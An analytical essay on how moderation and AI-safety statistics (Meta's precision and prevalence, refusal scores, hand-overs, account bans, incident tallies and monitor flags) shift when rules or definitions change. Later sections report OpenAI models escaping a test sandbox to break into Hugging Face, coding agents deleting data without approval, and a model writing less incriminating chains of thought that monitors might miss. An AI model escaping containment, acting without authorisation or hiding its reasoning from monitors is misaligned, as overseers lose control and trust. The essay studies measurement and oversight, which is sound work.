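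Precision also depends on the rule. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers sample the content the company acted on and label each item as violating or not "according to our policies". Suppose a system removes 700 items of type A, 200 of type B and 100 harmless ones. If the rule prohibits A and B, precision is 90%. If the company drops B from the rule but the system keeps removing it, precision falls to 70% even though the removals are identical. Once the system stops removing B, precision rises to 87.5%, still below 90% because the same 100 errors are a larger share of fewer removals.

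Narrowing a rule can therefore make precision look worse, but raising a threshold usually makes it look better, because the company stops making the removals it was least sure about. The narrower hate-speech rule is thus unlikely to have caused Meta's improvement in precision, which counts slightly in the company's favour. The higher thresholds are a likely cause, but they also let more violations through.

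A quarterly average can also hide a brief rise in errors. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If false positives doubled for one week out of thirteen, the quarterly total would rise by only about 8%. The choice of denominator can affect the reported error rate even more. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported the same mistaken removals both as about one in ten of all removals and as fewer than one in every thousand pieces of content produced.

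### Appeals and restored content

Appeals and the amount of content Meta restored also fell in early 2025. Meta said this corresponded to the drop in enforcement, which is reasonable. In the table above, appeals halve simply because removals do. People whose posts stay up have nothing to appeal, and a user upset by a newly permitted post has no removal to challenge.

Auditors examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021, which cover only Facebook. The figures show that the total number of appeals has little to do with accuracy.

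| Policy area | Content acted on | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 8.2 million | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Hate speech | 17.4 million | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Violent and graphic content | 25.2 million | 3,800 | 6,100 |
| Spam | 1.2 billion | 21,600 | 54.1 million |

Users appealed almost 10% of Meta's actions against bullying but only about 0.015% of those against violent and graphic content. If Meta shifted its effort from bullying to violent and graphic content, appeals would fall sharply whether or not its decisions improved. Meta restored about 2,500 times as much spam as users appealed, because it also restores content without an appeal when it discovers an error. Meta warned readers not to treat appeals as an indicator of accuracy, since people appeal for many reasons.

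Davy's main example is adult nudity and sexual activity, on which Meta took 66.6 million actions in late 2024, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users might have been posting more of it, or Meta might have become better at catching it or begun to remove innocent material. Appeals stayed level, which is evidence against the last explanation. But the number of successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were probably wrong.

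Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) reports that views of violating nudity fell that quarter on both Facebook and Instagram, a detail that Davy's example leaves out. Meta attributed the fall to adjustments in its proactive detection. Together, the figures suggest that a more aggressive detector caught more violations and more innocent posts, but they don't show how many of each.

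In 2019, a panel of outside experts asked Facebook to publish precision and recall, and warned against using overturned appeals as the only public measure of accuracy. More than six years later, Davy criticised the company for still not having done so. Meta's precision figures of December 2025 partly address this criticism, but the headline figure is a single average for each platform, so a surge of mistakes about nudity alone might barely change it.

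A rule change can also make old decisions look like errors. In late 2025 Meta announced that it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not enforcing policies that no longer existed. Lifting such bans is fair to the users, but if a company counts those reversals together with ordinary corrections, its earlier enforcement will look less accurate than it was at the time.

### Prevalence after the change

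In February 2025, Meta wrote that although it had stopped proactively removing certain content, it had so far seen no meaningful effect on prevalence. That later changed for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce mistakes |
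| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In late 2024, six or seven of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of violent content that broke the rules. By mid-2026 the figure had roughly tripled, to 20 or 21. Meta called the first rise, to nine (0.09%), a "small increase". It was small in absolute terms, but the figure had risen by more than a third in one quarter.

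Meta attributed part of the first rise, and all of the second, to its efforts to reduce mistaken removals. That is probably as clear an admission as a company will make that looser enforcement exposed people to more violating content. Meta also said it had taken steps to counter the rise, including improving its enforcement guidance.

The third quarter is much harder to interpret. The share had more than doubled since the first quarter, and Meta attributed the latest rises largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, the 0.06–0.07% of late 2024 was probably too low, because the earlier reviewers missed violations. The true increase since then would be less than threefold, but nobody outside Meta can calculate it without knowing how the old and new reviewers would have labelled the same sample.

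The most recent rise is also hard to explain. Meta attributes it to real-world events. This is plausible because wars and attacks produce a lot of graphic footage, and the share on Instagram rose at the same time, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. But Meta's AI-assisted measurement was due to begin with the same report, so the events and the change in measurement may both have contributed.

The reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram shows a grader effect more clearly. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta reported an apparent increase, attributed it to better measurement, and said there had been "no actual increase in views of the violating content". The figure rose again in the third quarter, and in the fourth it went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed both rises to changes in reviewer training and workflow. The fourth-quarter rise was roughly half, with no suggestion that users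 saw anything different. It was larger than the first rise in violent content, which Meta had partly blamed on its enforcement.

Meta usually credits a fall in prevalence to its technology, as it did when nudity on Facebook declined from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, but often attributes a rise to measurement or outside events. Each explanation may be correct, and the two admissions about violent content show that Meta doesn't always choose the flattering one. But the explanations all come from the company, and the published shares are not detailed enough to test them.

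### How far the quarters are comparable

SMEX (2025), a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, argued that readers could not directly compare Meta's figures for early 2025 with those of earlier quarters. Meta had loosened its content rules, so it would record fewer violations even if people posted just as much harmful material. SMEX also attributed the drop in mistakes to Meta removing less content, and called on the company to disclose how policy changes affect its numbers.

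This objection is hard to answer for hateful conduct. Meta rewrote that rule, and its reviewers label samples by the rule in force, so newly permitted insults no longer count as violations in the prevalence estimate. The objection about mistakes is also reasonable, given the arithmetic above, although Meta's precision figures suggest that removing less content doesn't fully explain the drop in mistakes.

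Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views, which its reviewers label whether or not its detectors flagged anything. Weaker detection should therefore push the figure up, as happened with violent content. This makes SMEX less persuasive when it argues that weaker enforcement itself makes prevalence too low because Meta now detects fewer violations. SMEX's general warning would apply to violent content only if Meta had also narrowed that rule or told its reviewers to be more lenient. The reviewer training that Meta described seems to have had the opposite effect.

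Meta's own case rests on the people whose posts it wrongly removed. If it was removing at least two million items a day and a tenth of those removals were mistakes, it was wrongly removing at least 200,000 items a day. *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, an announcement from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes how Meta took down a drag artist's video over a slur that the artist had applied to themself, a use that the rules allow. It also describes a dehumanising post about people with disabilities that Meta's systems had failed to catch. A higher threshold for removal makes the first kind of error rarer and the second more common, and how to weigh them is partly a question of values.

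Published data show that Meta removed far less content in early 2025 than before. It probably made fewer wrongful removals, and its precision is now around nine in ten by its own current rules. Violent content that broke the rules made up a larger share of views on Facebook, and Meta accepts that its changes contributed. The figures therefore don't support a claim that looser enforcement did no harm, but they leave the amount of harm uncertain.

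The data can't show whether people see more hate speech than before. When Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged in early 2025, it did not list hateful conduct among the exceptions. In late 2021, it had put hate speech at 0.02–0.03% of Facebook views. If the share is still near that level, it could rise by a quarter and remain within the published range, even without accounting for the narrower definition.

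A worldwide average could hide local increases as well. The Oversight Board asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven consequences, especially in countries in crisis. Suppose a country accounts for 2% of Facebook's views and its prevalence starts at the global average. If its violating views increased fivefold, global prevalence would rise by only 8%, for instance from 0.065% to 0.070%.

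Evidence from outside Meta points to more harm, though it measures something different. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported on an outside study and included Meta's reply that its own data showed stable prevalence of hate speech. Both findings could be correct, because researchers who count insults that Meta now permits could find a large rise while Meta correctly reports none.

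Surveys are even harder to compare with prevalence. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* covers a survey in which 66% of respondents had witnessed harmful content, such as hateful or violent material, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves freely. The groups behind the survey insisted that Meta's report did not reflect users' experience, but the 66% figure is compatible with a very low prevalence. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, someone who looks at 1,000 randomly chosen posts has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation. Pinterest's researchers suggest a measure closer to the survey question, the share of daily users who see at least one violating item, but it too would change whenever the company redefined a violation.

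## Refusal scores and account bans published by AI developers

Meta estimates prevalence from content that people viewed. AI developers more often publish test scores. They send a model a set of difficult requests, grade the answers and report the share that passed. The scores appear in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. A test avoids one weakness of a refusal count, because the company chooses the requests and changes in what users ask can't affect the score. But someone still has to grade each answer by a rule, usually the company's current one.

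### Ten answers under two rules

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a score called "not_unsafe", for which a language model checks that each answer contains nothing unsafe "according to relevant OpenAI policy". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its main score the "safe completion rate" and applies a similar standard, under which an answer or action passes unless OpenAI's safety policies disallow it.

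Suppose a company's policy forbids step-by-step instructions for picking locks. The company then decides to allow them unless the user has revealed a plan to break in somewhere. Here are ten invented answers from one model, graded under both rules:

| Answers | What the model did | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Refused | Safe | Safe |
| 4–6 | Explained in general terms how locks work | Safe | Safe |
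| 7–8 | Gave instructions to someone who stated no purpose | Unsafe | Safe |
| 9–10 | Gave instructions to someone who mentioned a neighbour's house | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Score | | 60% | 80% |

The score rises by 20 percentage points although the answers are identical.

OpenAI is open about this. The Astra card warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. Instead, OpenAI prints new results for some older models next to the new model's. This is much better than comparing across cards, and on this basis Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. (A small drop on hateful image prompts was within the range of chance.)

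A side-by-side comparison can still hide that a company has loosened its rule if both models are graded by the new one. Suppose an older model refused requests 7 and 8 but otherwise behaved like the one in the table. Under the old rule, the older model would score 80% and the new one 60%. Under the new rule, both would score 80%, so the card would show no difference. This example is invented, and Astra's scores may well reflect real improvement, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a looser rule produced them instead.

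Over-refusal scores provide a partial check. If one of the three refusals in the table was to a person who stated no purpose, it counts as an over-refusal under the new rule, so a model whose answers stay the same would look both safer and less helpful. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A change of rule alone is unlikely to explain that result, but a looser rule combined with training the model to follow it could.

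In the GPT-5 system card, one of the new models, gpt-5-main, scored significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that they broke the policy but were low in severity. If OpenAI had rewritten the policy to permit such mild cases, much of the decline would have disappeared from the table. Instead, OpenAI reported the decline and promised to work on it.

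### Replacing the test

Companies also change the questions in their tests. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed requests, and the company announced that it would soon stop publishing the results. It moved to Production Benchmarks, which use longer conversations that resemble real ones.

OpenAI's reason is a good one, since a test that every model passes can't measure progress, but such a test could still detect a decline. If a model that used to score 99% scored 90% under an unchanged grading rule, readers would know that something had weakened. By the time of the Astra card, OpenAI had also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, again because recent models had become too good at them.

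OpenAI built its new test, the Production Benchmarks, around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and cautions that error rates on it don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing questions this way can also favour newer models. If two equally safe models each fail 10% of requests, independently of each other, and a company builds a test entirely from the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them because the attackers had practised on earlier models.

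Anthropic's cards report the share of harmful requests that receive a harmless response and the share of benign requests that the model refuses. Its test categories also change. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it had updated its tracking and surveillance tests to keep up with new threats and adversarial behaviour, and described the model's overall performance as comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. For surveillance, such a comparison is informative only if both models took the same version of the test.

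A problem is also easier to see when its topic has its own score than when the topic is merged into a larger category. The summary of the Fable 5 card lists three areas of testing (the Usage Policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity) and mentions child safety separately as having room for improvement. In the later card for Opus 5, Anthropic listed child safety as a fourth area. If a developer merges 100 prompts with a score of 80% into a category of 1,000 prompts with a score of 99%, the combined score is 97.3%, and readers can no longer see that one in five answers on the smaller topic was harmful.

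OpenAI attaches change logs to its system cards, including the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the weeks after Astra's release, it used Astra's log to correct health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted, and to note that it had updated some alignment tests and rerun Astra on them. To detect a loosening of the policies that graders apply, a reader would need the same kind of log for those policies.

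### A score for one layer

OpenAI's main safety scores measure the model on its own. The company switches off system-level safeguards, such as separate classifiers, during these tests to see whether the underlying model behaves safely. If OpenAI later raised a classifier's threshold, these scores would stay the same.

A refusal rate measured on the finished product can hide a model that rarely refuses on its own. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the system-level classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused these requests throughout. A tester who saw only the full product would have reported the same perfect score for a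 model that refused on its own and one that rarely did.

SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. Such testing should work this way, and it succeeded here because SecureBio could test the layers separately.

A classifier that screens requests can hide a large drop in the model's own refusals. Suppose the classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 95% of those that get past it. Together they let through 0.05%. If the model's refusal rate falls to 5%, they let through 0.95%, or 19 times as many, yet the overall refusal rate falls only from 99.95% to 99.05%.

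A score can also depend on a product's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. The company can edit that prompt at any time, and a score published at launch would not reflect the edit. Developers who build their own products on the model write their own prompts.

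Users of the same product may get different rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and publishes separate scores for them. But if a company's age-prediction system started classifying more 16-year-olds as adults, those teenagers would get the looser rules while the scores for both groups stayed the same.

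### Limited answers and hand-overs

Refusal scores would be simpler to interpret if a model either refused or answered. Older versions of ChatGPT mostly did, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the request. The GPT-5 card explains that this worked well for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous.

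OpenAI began training its models to give "safe completions". It assesses the safety of the model's answer instead of classifying the request as good or bad, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the policy permits. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer, particularly on dual-use prompts, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

A company that adopts this method will probably record fewer refusals without allowing any additional dangerous detail. A company can also allow more dangerous detail without changing its refusal rate, which is harder to notice. Suppose a policy allows only general principles on some topic, and the company extends it to include practical troubleshooting. The model now gives fuller answers where it used to give partial ones. It refused nobody before or after the change, so the refusal rate stays at 0%. A grader using the current policy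 passes every answer from both periods, so the safety score stays at 100%.

Anthropic's alternative is to hand the request to another model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's output to train another) went to Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened and reported that over 95% of sessions involved no hand-over.

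That 95% is a share of sessions, so it can hide large changes in how many requests the system hands over. Suppose every session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain a hand-over. If the system hands over one request in each of those sessions, it hands over 0.25% of all requests. If it hands over every request in those sessions, it hands over 5%. In both cases, 95% of sessions have no hand-over.

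A count of hand-overs also doesn't show which model takes over. By August, biology requests on Fable 5 were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. Still, each time a company replaces the second model with a more capable one, the same hand-over may give the user more help. An outsider would have to test the second model's answers to judge that effect.

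### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

Fable 5's original restriction on requests about developing frontier language models was invisible to users. According to the system card, as reported by Fortune (2026), Fable 5 would still respond to these requests itself rather than hand them to a weaker model, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

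Someone counting refusals would have missed all of these cases, because each looked like an ordinary answer. A tester who graded the answers for safety would have passed them. Only a quality test, such as comparing answers to the same request with the safeguard on and off, could have revealed the difference.

After the complaints, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In the notice, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the company also told developers that their software would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company expected to flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

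Replacing secretly weakened answers with visible hand-overs would raise the count of refusals and hand-overs. At 0.03% of traffic, about 300 requests in every million would be counted as hand-overs instead of ordinary answers, plus any extra false positives from the visible version. Most of these would be requests that Anthropic was already restricting. Conversely, a company that replaced visible refusals with secretly weakened answers would report fewer refusals without becoming any more permissive.

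### What an 85% drop could mean

Anthropic attributes the 85% drop in biology hand-overs to a smaller safety margin and a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. An accompanying diagram shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use material without reaching it.

Suppose that before such an update the classifier hands over 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are dual-use, and that it misses no dual-use requests. Here are two ways to get an 85% drop:

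| | Before | After, improved classifier | After, looser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests handed over | 900 | 50 | 90 |
| Dual-use requests handed over | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| All hand-overs | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Precision | 10% | 67% | 40% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Precision improves in both cases, so a published precision figure wouldn't show which one had occurred. In the last column, the company could truthfully announce that its false positives had fallen by 90%, while the more capable model now answers 40 dual-use requests it used to pass on.

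To tell the two apart, someone has to examine the 850 requests whose outcome flipped. All of them are harmless in the middle column, but 40 are dual-use in the last column, where a random sample of 100 flipped requests would contain about five dual-use ones.

The measured recall also depends on which version of the classifier's constitution the person grading that sample follows. Anthropic rewrote the constitution as part of the update. If a rewrite like this reclassified those 40 requests as benign, a grader who followed the new text would find 60 dual-use requests, all of them caught, and report a recall of 100%. Grading the sample under the launch constitution as well would reveal the 40 reclassified requests.

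Anthropic's assurance that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content is also imprecise. "Generally" could mean that it catches 99.9% of such content or only 90%. The number of test requests matters too, because a classifier that misses none of 300 dual-use requests could still have a true miss rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which may be too high for a safeguard against biological weapons.

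There are good reasons to think the update was mainly an improvement. Anthropic had at first blocked almost all biology requests, so there were many harmless ones to unblock. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company about the new rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a hand-over, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. If Anthropic had wanted to pass off a general loosening as a technical fix, it probably would not have kept so much of the restriction that annoyed its scientific customers.

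For cybersecurity, the effects of rules and technology are harder to separate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had already relaxed one cybersecurity rule with Opus 5, which launched with the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps people defend their software. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The Opus 5 card announced this change and also reported a high rate of harmless responses. Both can be true because narrowing a classifier's scope needn't change the rate of harmless responses to prompts the company chose.

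### Sixteen times as many bans

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than twice as many in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it reported almost eight times the second-half number (Anthropic, 2026).

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
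|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The number of bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year. The totals don't establish whether Anthropic became stricter or more lenient, although a casual reader would conclude that it had become far stricter. Claude may have gained many users, spammers may have created accounts in bulk, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

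The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This may have happened because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different kind of user. The number of mistaken bans is also very uncertain. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, but if the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the true number would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably much too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

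Anthropic's published total of banned accounts covers very different offences and does not break them down. Anthropic widened the range after the first report by adding its terms of service and supported regions to the stated grounds. Besides dangerous requests, the *Usage Policy* itself prohibits using stolen payment methods, automating the creation of accounts and returning under a new account after a ban.

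A hypothetical company bans 200,000 accounts for seeking dangerous help and 490,000 for spam and similar abuse. It then loosens its rules on dangerous help and bans only 100,000 accounts for seeking it, while a wave of automated sign-ups raises bans for abuse to 11.3 million. Its total rises from 690,000 to 11.4 million, as Anthropic's did, even though bans for seeking dangerous help have halved. There is no sign that Anthropic loosened its rules this way, but its published totals would be the same if it had.

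A half-year total can also mix two versions of a rule. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes that took effect on September 15, 2025, eleven weeks into a reporting period. The 1.45 million bans for that period therefore fall partly under the old policy and partly under the new one.

### Child-safety reports

Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and sent it 15,079 reports in the same period a year later. One report may cover several images, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give a growth rate.

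The methods of detection changed as well. In early 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, the comparison of uploads with known images. By 2026 it had added the classifier for new images and a category for matters such as grooming and trafficking. The closest comparison is between the 613 pieces of content and the 12,614 later reports that came from hash matching, but even these have different units. (The three categories listed for 2026 add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total.)

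More reports are probably good for child protection, since the newer methods can find material that hash matching can't. But they are weak evidence of what Claude refuses to produce. A user can upload an illegal image without asking the model to create anything, and a classifier that finds more uploads doesn't change how likely the model is to write something harmful.

### An announced change of rules

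Anthropic's latest revision of its Usage Policy shows how an announced change would look in these statistics. On October 8, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the new text, which took effect on November 12. The company described most of the changes as clarifications. For example, it combined rules on fake accounts and covert influence campaigns from several parts of the old policy into one section.

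Two reporters described Anthropic's election rules differently. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, wrote that the company was tightening its election policy before the American midterms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new wording and found that the new version omitted a ban on personalised vote targeting based on individual profiles. The two accounts are compatible, because a policy can become stricter about deception and more permissive about targeting at the same time. A single number for "election enforcement" would combine the two changes.

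Rijo also noticed that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a user has broken the policy, not only when it learns that one has. The policy also adds warnings and limits on use to the possible responses. The lower standard could increase the number of bans, but using warnings in place of bans would reduce it. The new wording may partly describe existing practice, since Anthropic's transparency page already listed warnings in August 2025.

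These are the main changes that published figures might reflect:

| Change in the policy | Direction | Figures that could move |
|---|---|---|
| No blanket ban on personalised vote targeting | Looser | Share of conversations that break election rules; bans |
| Explicit ban on planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems | Stricter, or clearer | Bans |
| Ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models | Stricter | Bans |
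| Action on suspicion of a violation | Stricter | Bans, appeals and overturned bans |
| Automated publishing no longer classed as high-risk | Looser | Bans, at most |

The ban total is the least specific of these figures, and it is even less useful here because the new policy covers only the last 50 of the 184 days in the second half of 2026. If the policy reduced daily bans by a fifth, the half-year total would fall by about 5%, which is too small to notice after an eightfold rise in the previous period.

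The election figure is more closely related to the rule. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election policies. If that share refers to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations. Chance could easily have produced two or ten, so a repeat of the study would be unlikely to detect the end of the targeting ban. Anthropic published the figure in October, when the old policy was still in force, but the policy page it linked to now contains the new one.

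Harmless-response scores might change too, depending on how Anthropic treats its old test prompts. If the test includes requests for personalised vote targeting, the company could delete them, reclassify them as benign or keep grading them by the old rule. Deleting prompts that the model often answered would raise the score, and reclassifying them would add them to the benign requests that Anthropic uses to measure over-refusal.

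The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of policy violations. Under the new text, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", because the real-time safeguards also stop some legitimate work. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers. Those agreements, like its verification programmes, could reduce blocks without any change to the written policy.

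Refusal statistics would be least likely to reflect the relaxed rules for automated publishing. The old policy required a company that used Claude to generate articles for the public to have a person review them and to disclose the use of AI. Claude could write the articles whether or not the company complied, so if publishers now drop the human review, Claude will refuse no fewer requests than before.

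## Incident tallies and monitoring flags

Refusal and ban counts record how a company responded to its users. An incident tally is supposed to record what went wrong, such as an AI agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. It therefore measures harm more directly than a refusal count does, but whether an event is counted depends on several definitions, and a company can loosen any of them.

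### From an event to an entry

First, a person or a monitoring system has to notice the event. Someone then decides whether it is an incident and how severe it was. The published figure includes only incidents that meet a cut-off, and how many entries they count as depends on the counting unit.

Suppose a company's coding agents take 100 unauthorised actions in a quarter. The company notices them all, grades 30 as severe and publishes that number. Here is what the figure would be if the company loosened one definition at a time:

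| Step | Looser definition | Published tally |
|---|---|---|
| (Original definitions) | | 30 |
| Detection | A higher alert threshold misses a fifth of events | 24 |
| Classification | Events during internal tests don't count | 21 |
| Severity | Deleting data is severe only if there was no backup | 18 |
| Reporting cut-off | Only incidents fully investigated by the end of the quarter count | 25 |
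| Counting unit | All events in one user session count as one incident | 14 |

Every remaining entry is true. In the severity row, the agents deleted the same files as before, but 12 of the 30 events are now rated one grade lower. Together, the first four changes would leave about eight incidents if each affected the events independently.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated network and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI had previously monitored its employees' coding agents and many training runs. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, it extended monitoring to all work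 that involves tools, including evaluations. Wider monitoring can raise the number of flags, and narrower monitoring can lower it, even if the models' behavior stays the same.

Someone tallying incidents could also correctly count the attack once, or count each agent, action or victim. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, and KQED reports more than 17,000 automated actions. The AI Incident Database links to reports that the attackers also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and several other accounts.

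Even an accurate incident count leaves out anything that happened before the period it covers. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate agent activity from June 26 to July 13, although Mission Local notes that the company had detected irregular activity in May.

### What happened to recorded crime

Police statistics have had these problems for much longer. Someone has to notice a crime, report it and classify it before it enters the total. In April 1998 the Home Office, which sets the counting rules for police in England and Wales, added offences such as common assault and moved towards counting one crime per victim. It counted crimes over the next 12 months under both sets of rules. The total was about 4.5 million under the old rules, slightly lower than the year before, and about 5.1 million under the new rules, 14% higher than under the old ones.

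From April 2002, a national recording standard required police to accept a victim's account unless they had credible evidence against it. Recorded crime rose by about 7% over the next year. The Home Office estimated that the standard had added about 10%, so without the change recorded crime would probably have fallen by about 3%.

Both reforms made recording stricter, so the totals went up. If the police had instead demanded more proof from victims, the totals would have gone down, even though every recorded crime had really happened.

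Statisticians could tell a change in recording from a change in crime partly because they also had a victim survey, the British Crime Survey, which began in 1982. A new police recording rule doesn't change what victims report in a survey, and the British Crime Survey showed no rise in crime to match the jump in police figures. But it left out murder, crimes against businesses and, at that time, crimes against children.

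### GPT-6 Astra's flags

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it published a comparison similar to the Home Office's double count, but it kept the rule the same and changed the model. OpenAI said in its launch overview that Astra had received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the details.

OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had both models write a new ending, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor gave each ending a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

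| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Endings whose reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Both models had the same tasks, and according to the card, a single monitor graded both. But each model ran with its own system prompt, so the comparison is between two configured products. The card defines severity 3 and 4 but omits the monitor's instructions, so it is hard for outsiders to check where the boundaries lie.

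This design rules out the simplest kind of loosening, where a company grades the new model more leniently than the old one. Chance is also unlikely to explain the reduction. If the flags are independent, the counts are consistent with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%.

A drop in detection is harder to rule out. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It also found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's severe actions less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for an action as conspicuous as deleting data, which OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise from the actions alone. A smaller drop in detection could still explain part of the difference.

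Astra's reasoning also showed signs of test awareness more than three times as often as the other model's, and such awareness may improve a model's behavior. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This check can't exclude tasks where test awareness didn't appear in the written reasoning.

The absolute numbers are much more sensitive to the monitor's strictness than the ratio is, because so many flags are just below severity 3. The percentages for severity 1 and 2 amount to about 7,400 tasks for Astra and 10,600 for Sol. If a slightly stricter monitor had moved 1% of those up to severity 3, Astra would have had about 108 serious flags instead of 34, and Sol about 179 instead of 73. Astra's reduction relative to Sol would have been 40% instead of 53%. The way graders apply severity 3 could also change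 without anyone editing its definition. If users come to expect agents to borrow passwords, a grader may decide that a reasonable user would have anticipated that behavior.

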